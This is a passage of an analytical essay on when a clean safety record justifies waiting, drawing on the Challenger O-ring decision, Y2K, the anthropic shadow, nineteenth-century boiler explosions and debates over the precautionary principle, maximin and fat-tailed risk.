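Precursors are easy to recognize afterwards. Complicated machines often behave oddly, most oddities don't lead to accidents, and an operator that stopped for every one would never fly. Surviving damage can also be evidence of strength. Mulloy attributed the ring failure in April 1985 to a leak check that used too little pressure, so putty could hide a ring that was incapable of sealing. He said a stronger check would catch the next one. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that if the analysis had been wrong about the nozzle joint, it should also be suspect for the other joints. Her point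 is hard to answer. Once the predicted 0.090-inch maximum had proved wrong, NASA needed a better reason to trust the same kind of analysis elsewhere.

### Disasters that people prevented

A record may be clean because people worked hard to prevent accidents. Suppose that one of the county's light-decked bridges would collapse about every two years if nobody maintained them, and that replacing cracked hangers cuts this to once every 200 years. The county then has a 95% chance of going ten years without a collapse. Those ten years are a good reason to keep replacing hangers, but the county can learn almost nothing from them about what would happen if it stopped. People often call this the prevention paradox, although the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used that term for a measure that does a lot for a population but little for each person in it.

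The usual example is the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs would have read 2000 as 1900. Organisations spent the late 1990s finding and correcting these dates. The US Commerce Department put the American cost at about $100 billion, and worldwide estimates ran to several hundred billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

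The year 2000 date fault was real. After the date change, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated pregnant women's ages and classed more than 150 of them as having a low risk of a baby with Down's syndrome when their risk was high. Staff didn't discover the error until May. Repair teams elsewhere could find similar faults in advance by setting the clock forward on a test machine.

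It is harder to say whether the faults justified the cost. The economist John Quiggin has argued that much of the work was unnecessary and that many organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, yet they had few serious failures. Many small businesses did almost nothing and also had few. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who worked on the repairs as a consultant, and other defenders of the work reply that engineers removed serious faults before they could do harm. The countries that spent little may also have depended less on old, interconnected systems, and they could install software others had already paid to correct.

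The comparison with late starters is the best evidence available because it shows what happened with fewer precautions. It suggests that small firms with simple equipment could have spent less, but it is much weaker evidence about large banks or telephone networks, since few of their operators left the old code unchanged.

People who defend a precaution can say that nothing happened because they acted, even if the precaution was useless. To support the claim, they need to show what happened to someone who didn't take the precaution, or reproduce the fault in a copy of the system that wasn't repaired.

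### Disasters that nobody would survive to record

If an asteroid had wiped out our ancestors, nobody would be here to count asteroid impacts. No one who studies their planet's history will find a disaster that killed everyone. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that this makes the worst natural disasters look rarer than they are. The anthropic shadow is the set of past events that no survivor could observe.

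In their simplest example, a giant volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Among 1,000 planets like Earth, about 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on about 50 of those. Adding the 500 planets without an eruption gives 550 inhabited planets, of which only 50, or one in 11, have had an eruption. The survivors therefore see a frequency of about 9%, while the true chance is 50%, about 5.5 times as high.

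If P is the chance of an eruption and Q the chance of surviving one, the frequency among survivors is

PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

This frequency approaches zero as Q does, whatever P is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history should give us no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. They think the problem affects hazards whose frequency we know mainly from traces on Earth, such as supervolcanoes. Other kinds of evidence can reduce the problem. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) uses the ages of planets instead of Earth's survival, and arrives at an upper limit of one planet-destroying catastrophe per billion years from causes outside human control.

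Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed. Survivors on a dangerous planet will indeed tend to find few eruptions in their past, but dangerous planets seldom have survivors. Suppose there are a million dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption is 50% in each period, and a million safer ones, where it is one in 11. On both kinds, people have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. After 11 periods:

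| | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Still have people | about 1,400 | about 391,000 |
| Still have people, with exactly one past eruption | about 540 | about 38,600 |

The survivors on dangerous planets have seen one eruption each on average, as Ćirković and colleagues would predict. But someone who knows only that their planet has had one eruption in 11 periods should be almost 99% sure that it is one of the safer ones, so the observed frequency of one in 11 is a good guide. The factor of 5.5 comes from starting with a known danger and working out what survivors would see, whereas people with a historical record have to infer the danger from it.

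A defender of the anthropic shadow could reply that survivors were bound to find themselves on a planet that had survived, so their survival is no evidence about the risk. Thomas answers by imagining an observer on Mars, whom eruptions on Earth can't harm. She can take Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. A person on Earth can know all the same facts about Earth's history, and the fact that they live there has no bearing on how likely such eruptions are. This argument depends on how people should reason about their own existence and place in the world, which philosophers dispute, as Thomas acknowledges. Still, it is hard to see why living on Mars instead of Earth should change an observer's estimate.

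The dispute makes little practical difference for a young technology. If the catastrophe in question would kill everyone, four years without one are no evidence of safety under the shadow argument. Under Thomas's argument, they count as much as four years without any other kind of accident, but so short a record can rule out only a very high yearly risk.

### Evidence that conditions have changed

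A claim that conditions have changed needs its own evidence, because anyone can raise objections like these against any clean record. No flight is exactly like the one before, and every machine has some quirk that a critic can call a warning. Someone who accepted every such objection would have to ignore the Airbus A320's 62 million flights.

The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had some evidence that the earlier flights were a poor guide. They could show that the joint temperature would be well below the range of those flights. That was not enough by itself, because a launch can differ from earlier ones in many ways that don't matter, but they also had a test of the O-rings that linked cold to how the joint sealed. They could have found more evidence in the flight record, since damage was more common on the colder flights, but nobody at NASA or Thiokol had properly compared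 damage with temperature.

A manager could reasonably have cited some evidence for launching. The Commission's list includes three ground firings of the booster at 40°F to 49°F, none of which damaged the seals. But those temperatures were still above 31°F, and the engineers had fired the motors lying on their sides, whereas the shuttle's boosters stand upright at launch. The Commission criticised the test programme for that difference. To settle the question, NASA could have fired a booster upright at 31°F, or at least repeated the ring test at that temperature. If the cold ring had sprung back as quickly as a warm one, the case for delay would have been much weaker.

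Changes in how people use a machine deserve the same scrutiny as changes in the weather. Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk could rise when NASA gave up safety margin for better performance. Many flights might pass before this trade showed up in the number of vehicles lost, but engineers can measure the reduction in margin immediately.

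## The case for waiting and learning from failures

The best case for waiting combines the practical and historical arguments. Its defenders expect a new technology to fail and people to learn from the failures, so the case doesn't depend on an absence of past incidents.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued this in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He distinguished anticipation, which means predicting harms and preventing them, from resilience, which means coping with harms once they appear and learning from them. A government that bans a possibly dangerous drug is anticipating, while a drug industry that can quickly develop treatments for new diseases makes a society resilient.

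Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy. A planner can imagine far more dangers than will ever occur, and money spent on the wrong ones is wasted, whereas wealth and technical skill help against almost anything. Precautions can also replace one risk with another. If a regulator bans a slightly toxic chemical that people have used for decades, manufacturers may switch to one that nobody knows much about. And if people may try only what they already know to be safe, they make fewer mistakes but also learn less.

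He also argued that wealthier people are healthier, so an expensive rule can cause deaths by making people poorer. *Risks in the Modern World*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, uses this argument to propose that a rule must prevent more deaths than it causes. This test is fair, but it doesn't favour waiting in general, because a cheap rule against a large harm passes it easily.

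In *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated four days after the accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident had refuted him. He thought it showed that risk is part of life. The accident did fit his theory in one way, because it killed nobody at the time and the industry learned a good deal from it. But it couldn't show whether people should also wait to learn from a much deadlier accident.

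### Early control is blind and late control is expensive

In 1980, David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, argued that early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him as saying that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, people and institutions have adjusted to the technology, and some have an interest in keeping it as it is. Early ignorance of the harms is therefore a reason to wait, though the difficulty of controlling the technology later counts against waiting.

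Collingridge's own answer was to choose technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost. A country with many small power plants can drop a bad design more easily than one with a few giant plants, though it gives up some economies of scale. He treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure as warning signs, and found them in nuclear power and the space shuttle, among other projects. Judging how hard a technology will be to change also requires a forecast, but that is usually easier than predicting how it will fail.

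Rules can also be hard to correct once they are in place. In 1865 Parliament limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Legislators were thinking of steam engines that weighed 12 tons or more, some of which had already killed people. The same speed limit applied to the much lighter motor cars of the 1890s until Parliament raised it in 1896.

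### What delay is worth

Some precautions are themselves irreversible. If a power company installs equipment to clean its smoke and the pollution turns out to be harmless, the company can't get its money back. If it waits, it can still decide whether to install the equipment. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value."

Damage can also be irreversible, in which case acting early keeps the choice open. Economists disagree about which effect tends to be larger. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, reports that the sunk cost of environmental policy often matters more than the permanence of the damage. *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* found the opposite for most of the climate scenarios it examined.

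Suppose a town's factories plan to use a new type of boiler for four years. Either the design is sound and never causes a disaster, or it has a flaw that gives a 4% chance of one each year. The town thinks the two equally likely. A disaster costs 1,000, and full precaution costs 10 a year. If the town takes no precaution in the first year, its expected loss that year is 0.5 × 0.04 × 1,000, or 20. If it then learns whether the design is flawed, it can limit precaution in the remaining three years to the case where there is a flaw, at an expected cost of 0.5 × 30, or 15.

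| Policy | Year 1 | Years 2 to 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution throughout, learning nothing | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Waiting, and small incidents reveal the truth within a year | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Waiting, learning nothing | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Precaution, and a test reveals the truth within a year | 10 | 15 | 25 |

These figures assume that the precaution works perfectly and that the town can start or stop it at no extra cost. They also assume that the yearly risk stays the same, that there is at most one disaster a year, and that one disaster doesn't prevent another. The small incidents and the test cost nothing and always give the right answer. That answer comes at the end of the first year, and the town acts on it immediately. Costs in year four count as much as costs today. The town cares only about the average cost, so it is indifferent between paying 40 for certain and taking a 4%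 chance of losing 1,000. The calculation also requires probabilities that nobody may have for a new technology.

The figure of 80 applies to a town that learns nothing even from a disaster, although a disaster would prove that the design was flawed. If the town instead adopted the precaution after its first disaster, the expected cost would fall only to about 76, because even a flawed design has an 85% chance of getting through four years without a disaster. Nearly all the benefit of waiting comes from small incidents that reveal the flaw before a disaster does.

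Incidents also have to reveal the truth quickly. If they took two years, waiting would cost 50, which is more than four years of precaution would cost. The break-even point is 16 months. If a disaster cost more than 1,250, precaution throughout would be cheaper than waiting, even if incidents revealed the truth in a year.

The test is the best policy here because the town can stop paying for the precaution if the result is good. If the town instead had to pay for all the remaining years at once, with no refund, precaution with a test would cost 40, because a good result would come too late to save any money. Waiting for small incidents would then be cheapest, at 35, so option value would favour delay. Waiting is also better if the precaution costs more than 20 a year, because skipping it in the first year then saves more than the expected loss.

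### What boiler explosions taught, and what they cost

Steam boilers are a good historical test of waiting to regulate, because Britain and the United States left most of them unregulated for decades. In the 18th century, boilers rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch and seldom exploded. Early in the 19th century, engineers began to use pressures above 30 pounds, and many operators of the new boilers didn't understand them. Some put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure.

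American steamboats provide the best evidence for trial and error. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated that boiler explosions on the western rivers, mainly the Mississippi and its tributaries, fell from an average of 44 per billion person-miles in 1825–29 to eight in 1848–52. Much of the improvement came from many small changes by craftsmen. One was a separate pump for the boiler's water, which rivermen called the "doctor". Most explosions had happened at or near docks, because the earlier pump ran off the main engine and stopped when the boat did. Rivermen knew that boilers tended to explode when their water was low, though not why, and the doctor kept them supplied even when the boat was stopped.

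But travel grew about fortyfold between 1825 and 1852, so the yearly number of deaths rose even as each journey became safer. The estimates imply 30 deaths in 1825, 238 in 1852 and about 2,500 over the whole period.

Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852. The 1838 act required inspections but gave no criteria for them, and each inspector lived on the fees that boat owners paid him. Langlois and colleagues found that it had no measurable effect. The 1852 act made inspectors test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. It also required a locked safety valve and let inspectors license engineers. There were 47 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with about 130 if the earlier trend had continued. Something else may have changed at the same time, and the doctor pump had spread only shortly before, but the drop was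 sudden and large.

So far, this evidence mostly supports waiting. Trial and error had cut the rate by four-fifths before any effective rule existed, a vague rule did nothing, and a detailed one worked. But the detailed rule probably could have come earlier, which makes the case for waiting much weaker. In 1817, a panel in Philadelphia recommended a locked safety valve and pressure tests for boilers, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Pennsylvania's legislature ignored the recommendation. A British parliamentary committee also called for inspection and testing of steamboat boilers that year.

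Better evidence followed in the 1830s, when the Franklin Institute, a society of Philadelphia craftsmen and scientists, tested boilers with federal money and burst some on purpose in a quarry. Its investigators showed that a slow rise in pressure could destroy a boiler as thoroughly as a sudden one, and disproved the theory that water inside a boiler broke down into explosive gas. They recommended inspections and minimum standards in 1836, but the House of Representatives didn't act until the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in 1838 and killed about 150 people. Explosions on the western rivers killed another 1,557 people from 1839 to 1852. Better rules wouldn't have prevented all of these deaths, but lack of knowledge was no longer the main reason for delaying them.

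In Britain, waiting had worse results. Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, gives these figures for boilers on land:

| Decade | Recorded explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1830s | 42 | 77 |
| 1840s | 104 | 209 |
| 1850s | 248 | 486 |
| 1860s | 483 | 710 |

Better record-keeping and the spread of steam power account for some of the rise in recorded deaths. But from about 1840 deaths grew faster than the horsepower of stationary engines, so there is no sign of the steady improvement seen on the American rivers.

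Manufacturers in Manchester set up a voluntary boiler inspection service in 1855. Its founder, William Fairbairn, said it was partly meant to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". This was the kind of resilience that Wildavsky admired, and insurance companies soon offered inspections too. But fewer than half of the 635 firms invited to join Fairbairn's service did so at the start, and insurers sometimes skipped the inspection when a policy was small.

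In 1869 three members of Parliament proposed compulsory boiler inspection. The inspection and insurance companies opposed it, and one insurer warned that a code of rules would hold back improvements in boilers. A select committee, whose chairman sat on the committee of Fairbairn's association, rejected the proposal in 1871. It thought that explosions, especially those that inspection could prevent, were too rare to justify compulsion, and that government inspectors would make owners less careful. By then Britain had recorded 1,565 deaths from boiler explosions since 1800, almost certainly an undercount. The *Boiler Explosions Act 1882* provided for inquiries after explosions.

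American factories waited even longer for a legal boiler code. *Steam*, an engineering handbook of the time, recorded 198 explosions in 1887, which killed or badly wounded 652 people. *Engineering History*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), reports that no state had a legal boiler code in March 1905, when a boiler exploded at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The explosion killed 58 people and injured 117. ASME published its first boiler code in 1915, and it describes the Brockton disaster as the event that proved the need for boiler laws. *Boiler Accident Reports*, from ACHR News, found that boilers and pressure vessels killed fewer than 13 people a year across North America from 1992 to 2001. The codes contributed to the decline, but so did better materials and the electric motors that replaced many factory engines.

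### What has to be true for people to learn in time

Society could survive boiler explosions and learn from them. Even after the loss of the *Moselle*, there were plenty of engineers to study the problem and boats to improve. But trial and error makes later users safer only after other people have been harmed, and those people often never agreed to the risk. Bartrip quotes evidence about a boiler explosion that brought down a bobbin factory beside a school and crushed eight children in the playground.

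Nobody gains even that much from a disaster that destroys the society that would have learned from it. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm in advance. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already written that when the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they couldn't recover. For example, if a disaster with the town's boilers cost 100,000 instead of 1,000, one year of waiting would cost 2,000 on average, while four years of precaution would cost 40.

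The causes of boiler explosions were often hard to trace. By 1866 the engineer Edward Marten, in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, had collected records of 1,046 explosions, including those on ships and railways, but he couldn't classify the cause of 397. British inquests often had no engineer to advise them, and juries usually returned a verdict of accidental death. That same year a jury in Leicester blamed an explosion on steam turning into explosive gas, 30 years after the Franklin Institute had disproved that theory. When an investigation after the event can't help, people have to find the causes beforehand, from precursors or from tests like those in the quarry.

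Only about 48 of Britain's perhaps 100,000 to 200,000 boilers exploded in an average year of the 1860s, so after most explosions there was time to fix others. Corrosion, one of the most common causes Marten could identify, usually took years to thin a plate. But owners didn't always use that time. At Aberaman in Wales, people had watched corrosion spread for years and thought it harmless before two boilers exploded together in 1864.

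If a disaster can happen only once, a government that waits for a warning can act only between the first recognisable precursor and the disaster. Someone who proposes to wait should be able to say what that precursor would look like, how long before the disaster it would appear, and how quickly a government would respond. Congress took 35 years to adopt the locked valve and the pressure test that the Philadelphia panel had recommended, even though boilers were exploding nearly every year.

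## The precautionary principle and its critics

People who want to act before the first disaster often appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require action against serious harm before anyone has proved that the harm will occur. Critics reply that the weak versions change nothing and that nobody could obey the strong ones. Some versions avoid both criticisms, but only because they require some evidence of danger first.

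### A weak version and a strong one

Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle in 1992, as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under it, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". The mention of irreversible damage fits the idea of option value, since such damage takes away later choices.

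Principle 15 removes one excuse for doing nothing and requires little else. Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that people who take no precautions still comply as long as they don't give scientific uncertainty as their reason. The principle is a good answer to someone who opposes a safety rule because nobody has proved that the disaster can happen, but it doesn't answer an airline that cites the Airbus A320's 62 million flights as evidence that a failure is rare.

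In January 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin and agreed on a stronger version of the principle. The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) holds that when an activity threatens the environment or people's health, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if nobody has fully proved how the activity causes the harm. It doesn't require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective. It also puts the burden of proof on the "proponent of an activity, rather than the public."

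How hard it is to meet the burden of proving safety depends on what counts as proof. If an aircraft maker had to prove a rate of no more than one failure in a billion hours from flight records alone, no new aircraft would carry passengers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* says critics often assume that the proponent of an activity must prove safety with certainty, whereas supporters usually mean proof to a set standard. The article also gives a practical argument for placing the burden on the proponent. A company that has to show its product is safe has a reason to look for hazards, while one whose product is presumed safe may prefer not to look.

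### Three parts that can change

The philosopher Neil Manson found the same structure in every version of the principle, as Turner and Hartzell report. There is a harm condition (Manson calls it a damage condition), a knowledge condition and a remedy. If an activity might cause a certain kind of harm, and the evidence for this reaches a certain level, then someone should take a certain precaution. Changing any one part can make the rule much stronger or weaker, as the county's light-decked bridge shows:

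| | Harm | Knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | A collapse that could kill people | A wind-tunnel test shows how it could happen | Close the bridge in gales |
| Stronger: wider harm | Any wind damage, even to the paint | Same | Same |
| Stronger: less evidence | A collapse that could kill people | Nobody can rule it out | Same |
| Stronger: harsher remedy | A collapse that could kill people | A wind-tunnel test shows how it could happen | Close the bridge for good |
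| Weaker: milder remedy | A collapse that could kill people | A wind-tunnel test shows how it could happen | Fit strain gauges and publish the readings |

Requiring less evidence before acting probably makes the biggest difference here. If a county had to close every bridge whose collapse it couldn't completely rule out, it would have to close all of them whenever the wind rose.

### Precautions that carry risks of their own

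The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of the strong versions of the precautionary principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he takes a strong version to mean that governments must regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that such a rule is paralysing, because it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. If a government demands years of tests before a new drug goes on sale, some patients will die without it, but with fewer tests the drug itself may kill people.

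One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. The government was considering cutting the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to ten, which would cost more than $200 million a year and save between five and 112 lives annually. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency warned that the cost could force small water companies to close, and that their customers might then dig private wells containing even more arsenic. A rule against all possible health risks would therefore both require and forbid the lower limit.

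Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this problem because they look at one risk at a time. They also tend to mind a loss more than a missed benefit, and to worry most about dangers that come easily to mind.

Sunstein does not object to weak versions of the principle, such as Principle 15, but considers them a truism that matters only when someone demands certainty before acting. That demand is fairly common, though. He himself cites a survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem.

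The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this pair of criticisms a dilemma, since the principle seems to be either trivial or incoherent. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), answers with a requirement of proportionality, which has two parts:

1. **Consistency.** A version of the principle must not recommend against its own precaution.
2. **Efficiency.** If several precautions pass the consistency test, choose the cheapest.

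To apply this, a regulator first sets a safety target and counts any failure to meet it as the harm. The regulator then picks the lowest standard of evidence that still gives a consistent rule. Suppose the target in the arsenic case is no additional deaths, and a plausible mechanism counts as enough evidence. A lower limit alone fails the test because it could plausibly drive people to worse wells. If the government also pays for the small companies' filters, that objection no longer applies and the lower limit can pass. It would then be more efficient to pay only the companies that would otherwise close.

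This answers the paralysis objection in many cases. But regulators still have to foresee a precaution's side effects, which can be as uncertain as the original hazard. Cost counts against a precaution only when it amounts to a harm of the kind the rule covers, so a consistent precaution could still be a poor use of money. And if every option could plausibly lead to catastrophe, regulators have to compare how likely and how bad the catastrophes are, which is ordinary risk analysis.

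Another reply is that the risks of acting and of waiting are rarely equal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a European collection of case studies in which long delays led to serious harm. The collection's editors were looking for late responses, so it can't show how often early action would have been a mistake. Steel examined cases that critics had called excessive precaution and found that in many of them governments had imposed no regulation. In others the rule was mild and easy to reverse, such as an American warning label on products containing saccharin. This is better evidence, though it doesn't remove the problem of delayed drugs.

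### A conflict with the axioms of rational choice

Even a regulator who avoided paralysis might still be choosing irrationally. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, proved two theorems to show that the principle conflicts with reasonable conditions on any decision rule. In the simpler case, the principle is that if one option is more likely than another to cause a fatal outcome, and the fatal outcomes are equally bad, we should choose the other option. The conditions are roughly these:

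1. **Total order.** We can rank any two options, and the rankings fit together. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
2. **Dominance.** If one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, we don't rank it lower.
3. **The Archimedean condition.** A large enough improvement in the ordinary outcomes can exactly make up for a small enough increase in the chance of a fatal one.

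The third condition is the main source of conflict. Suppose that two drugs relieve migraine, and that the second is very slightly more likely to kill the patient. The Archimedean condition implies that, if the extra risk is small enough, some higher rate of relief would make the second drug as good as the first. Peterson's version of the principle contradicts this, because it ranks the first drug as better however many more patients the second one helps.

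Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, rejects Peterson's proof on three grounds. Peterson's treatment of uncertainty isn't general enough, since his principle applies only when we know which option is more likely to be fatal, and people often turn to precaution because they don't know. The Archimedean condition assumes that deaths and ordinary benefits are comparable, which some people deny. Finally, Boyer-Kassem thinks Peterson's formal rule is a poor statement of the principle.

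The second reply is hard to defend because people who think that no amount of ordinary benefit can outweigh any increase in the risk of death would have trouble justifying a drive to the beach. A later paper, *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that impossibility results remain even if some options can't be ranked against each other and the Archimedean condition is much weaker.

The third reply is more convincing as a defence of Principle 15, which requires only cost-effective measures, not minimising the chance of death regardless of everything else. Peterson's result is good reason to reject rules that give safety absolute priority. He also accepted the principle as a guide to what to believe. In his view, it is better for regulators to treat a safe substance as dangerous than to treat a dangerous one as safe.

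### Catastrophes that are merely possible

The strongest rule in the bridge example required action whenever nobody could rule out a disaster. Manson calls this kind of rule the catastrophe principle, and he objects that a precaution might also cause a catastrophe. A new crop might ruin the world's harvests, but banning it might deprive the world of the only crop that could survive some future blight. Turner and Hartzell compare this to an old objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. The old objection is that, for all anyone knows, there is a god who punishes people for believing out of fear.

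The usual reply is to require a minimum standard of evidence. The philosopher Hopster notes that scholars of the precautionary principle disagree about much else but seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility. Under that standard, the story about the future blight fails unless someone can name a disease that could plausibly destroy the existing crops and explain why the new crop would resist it.

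The standard is hard to set. If it is too high, the principle no longer applies to uncertain dangers, which are the ones it is supposed to address. A county that insisted on seeing a real bridge twist apart before acting would again be waiting for the disaster. Steel adds that a minimum standard doesn't prevent paralysis by itself, because the harm from a precaution may meet the standard too, as with the private wells in the arsenic case. Regulators therefore need the consistency test as well.

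### Choosing the option with the best worst case

Maximin is a rule for choosing without probabilities. It selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *‘We simply do not know’*, quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Under option A, you will either receive $100 or be shot. Under option B, you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B.

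Gardiner doesn't recommend maximin for every decision. Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, he restricts it to cases that meet these conditions:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people choosing care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable results.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

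Suppose the county can build either a heavy deck or a cheaper light one, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that the light deck will twist apart during its life. The numbers are net benefits:

| | The wind is harmless | The wind twists a light deck apart |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy deck | 95 | 95 |
| Light deck | 100 | −10,000 |

Under maximin, the county should choose the heavy deck. This is reasonable because the county gives up at most 5 and avoids any chance of losing 10,000. Maximising expected value would lead to the same choice unless the chance of twisting was below about one in 2,000, and 20 bridge-years without a collapse are too few to show that it is.

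Now suppose the county is choosing between two road surfaces that are equally safe. The figures come from an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

| | Mild winters | Harsh winters |
|---|---|---|
| Surface 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Surface 2 | 15 | 5 |

Maximin selects surface 1 because its worst result is 6, while surface 2's is 5. The county gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid losing 1. Surface 2 has the higher expected value unless the chance of harsh winters is above 89%. Gardiner's conditions exclude this case because the county cares about the possible gain and could easily accept a result of 5.

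Steel thinks the conditions make Gardiner's rule nearly trivial. If a precaution costs little and prevents a possible catastrophe, most decision rules recommend it. Expected value, for example, favors the heavy deck over a wide range of probabilities. Gardiner's rule doesn't help with harder choices, where precaution is expensive. Sunstein makes a similar complaint. He imagines a society that faces as many as 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it paid to prevent each one, it might have nothing left for a lesser disaster with a 90% chance of happening.

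Gardiner thought a reasonable case could be made that genetically modified crops met the conditions, but Sunstein also points out that this example now looks badly out of date. About AI, Sunstein argues that eliminating the worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. That is a strong objection to a ban, but whether the second condition holds depends on the precaution as well as the technology. Banning light decks might cost the county a great deal more than requiring a wind-tunnel test, which would cost very little. Sunstein still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn would be imprudent.

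Defenders of maximin also have to explain why they prefer it to other cautious rules. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a dying lake. Adding a chemical might save it, might make no difference because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. The death of the lake counts as −12, and the chemical's harm to land animals as −5. The worst result of adding the chemical is −17, because the lake may die anyway, while the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so maximin recommends doing nothing. Minimax regret compares each option with the best choice in each case and selects the one with the smallest maximum shortfall. It recommends adding the chemical, which could turn out at most 5 worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing could turn out 7 worse than adding it. Hansson considers maximin the more precautionary rule, but a person trying to save the lake could reasonably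 disagree.

### Fat-tailed losses

Writing about climate change in 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman reached a conclusion similar to Gardiner's while still using probabilities. He argued that the worst cases can dominate an ordinary expected-value calculation if losses are fat-tailed, meaning that their probability falls only slowly as they get larger.

To see how this works, let C be a society's consumption as a share of today's, and suppose that its welfare is −1/C. Economists often use formulas of this kind, because a given loss hurts more when people are already poor. Welfare today is −1. It would be −10 if consumption fell to a tenth of its present level and −100 if it fell to a hundredth. Multiplying each result by its probability gives its contribution to expected welfare:

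| Consumption falls to | Welfare | Probability (fat tail) | Contribution | Probability (thinner tail) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | −10 | 1 in 100 | −0.1 | 1 in 100 | −0.1 |
| One hundredth | −100 | 1 in 1,000 | −0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | −0.01 |
| One thousandth | −1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −0.001 |

The contributions never exceed about 0.11 in total with the thinner tail, however many rows we add. With the fat tail, every new row adds another 0.1, so the expected loss has no limit. A society that maximised expected welfare would then give up almost everything to remove the risk.

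Weitzman expected fat tails where experience is short. Even if the possible damage follows a bell curve, people have to estimate its width from a limited number of observations. The curve may be much wider than it looks, and allowing for this makes extreme outcomes far more likely than the best estimate of the curve suggests. On this argument, a short record without disasters is a reason for more caution.

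The economist William Nordhaus objected that the unlimited loss depends on a formula in which welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Anyone who accepted that formula would pay almost any price to avoid the tiniest chance of losing everything, whether from an asteroid or any other remote danger. In practice, people accept small risks of death for modest benefits. Limiting how bad the worst outcome can be makes the expected loss finite, but its size depends heavily on the limit. If the fat-tailed table stops at one thousandth of today's consumption, the total is 0.3. If it continues to one millionth, the total is 0.6. Weitzman agreed that the calculation needs a limit and thought that the difficulty of choosing one was part of the problem. His argument gives us good reason to study extreme outcomes, but it is a poor basis for deciding how much to spend on preventing them.

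### What can count as evidence before the first disaster

A past disaster is one way to meet the knowledge condition, but there are others. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible. These can draw on how well the threat fits with established knowledge, how much the hypothesis explains, and whether there are similar cases. Resnik doesn't require a probability, and a threat can be plausible even if it is very unlikely.

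When there has been no disaster, the best substitute evidence is probably a mechanism whose steps people have tested separately. The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had never seen a shuttle lost, but their test of cold O-rings met the knowledge condition. The harm was the death of the crew, and the remedy was to wait for a warmer day. That remedy passes Steel's tests because nobody had a plausible account of how a short delay would kill anyone, and waiting cost much less than redesigning the joint before the next flight.

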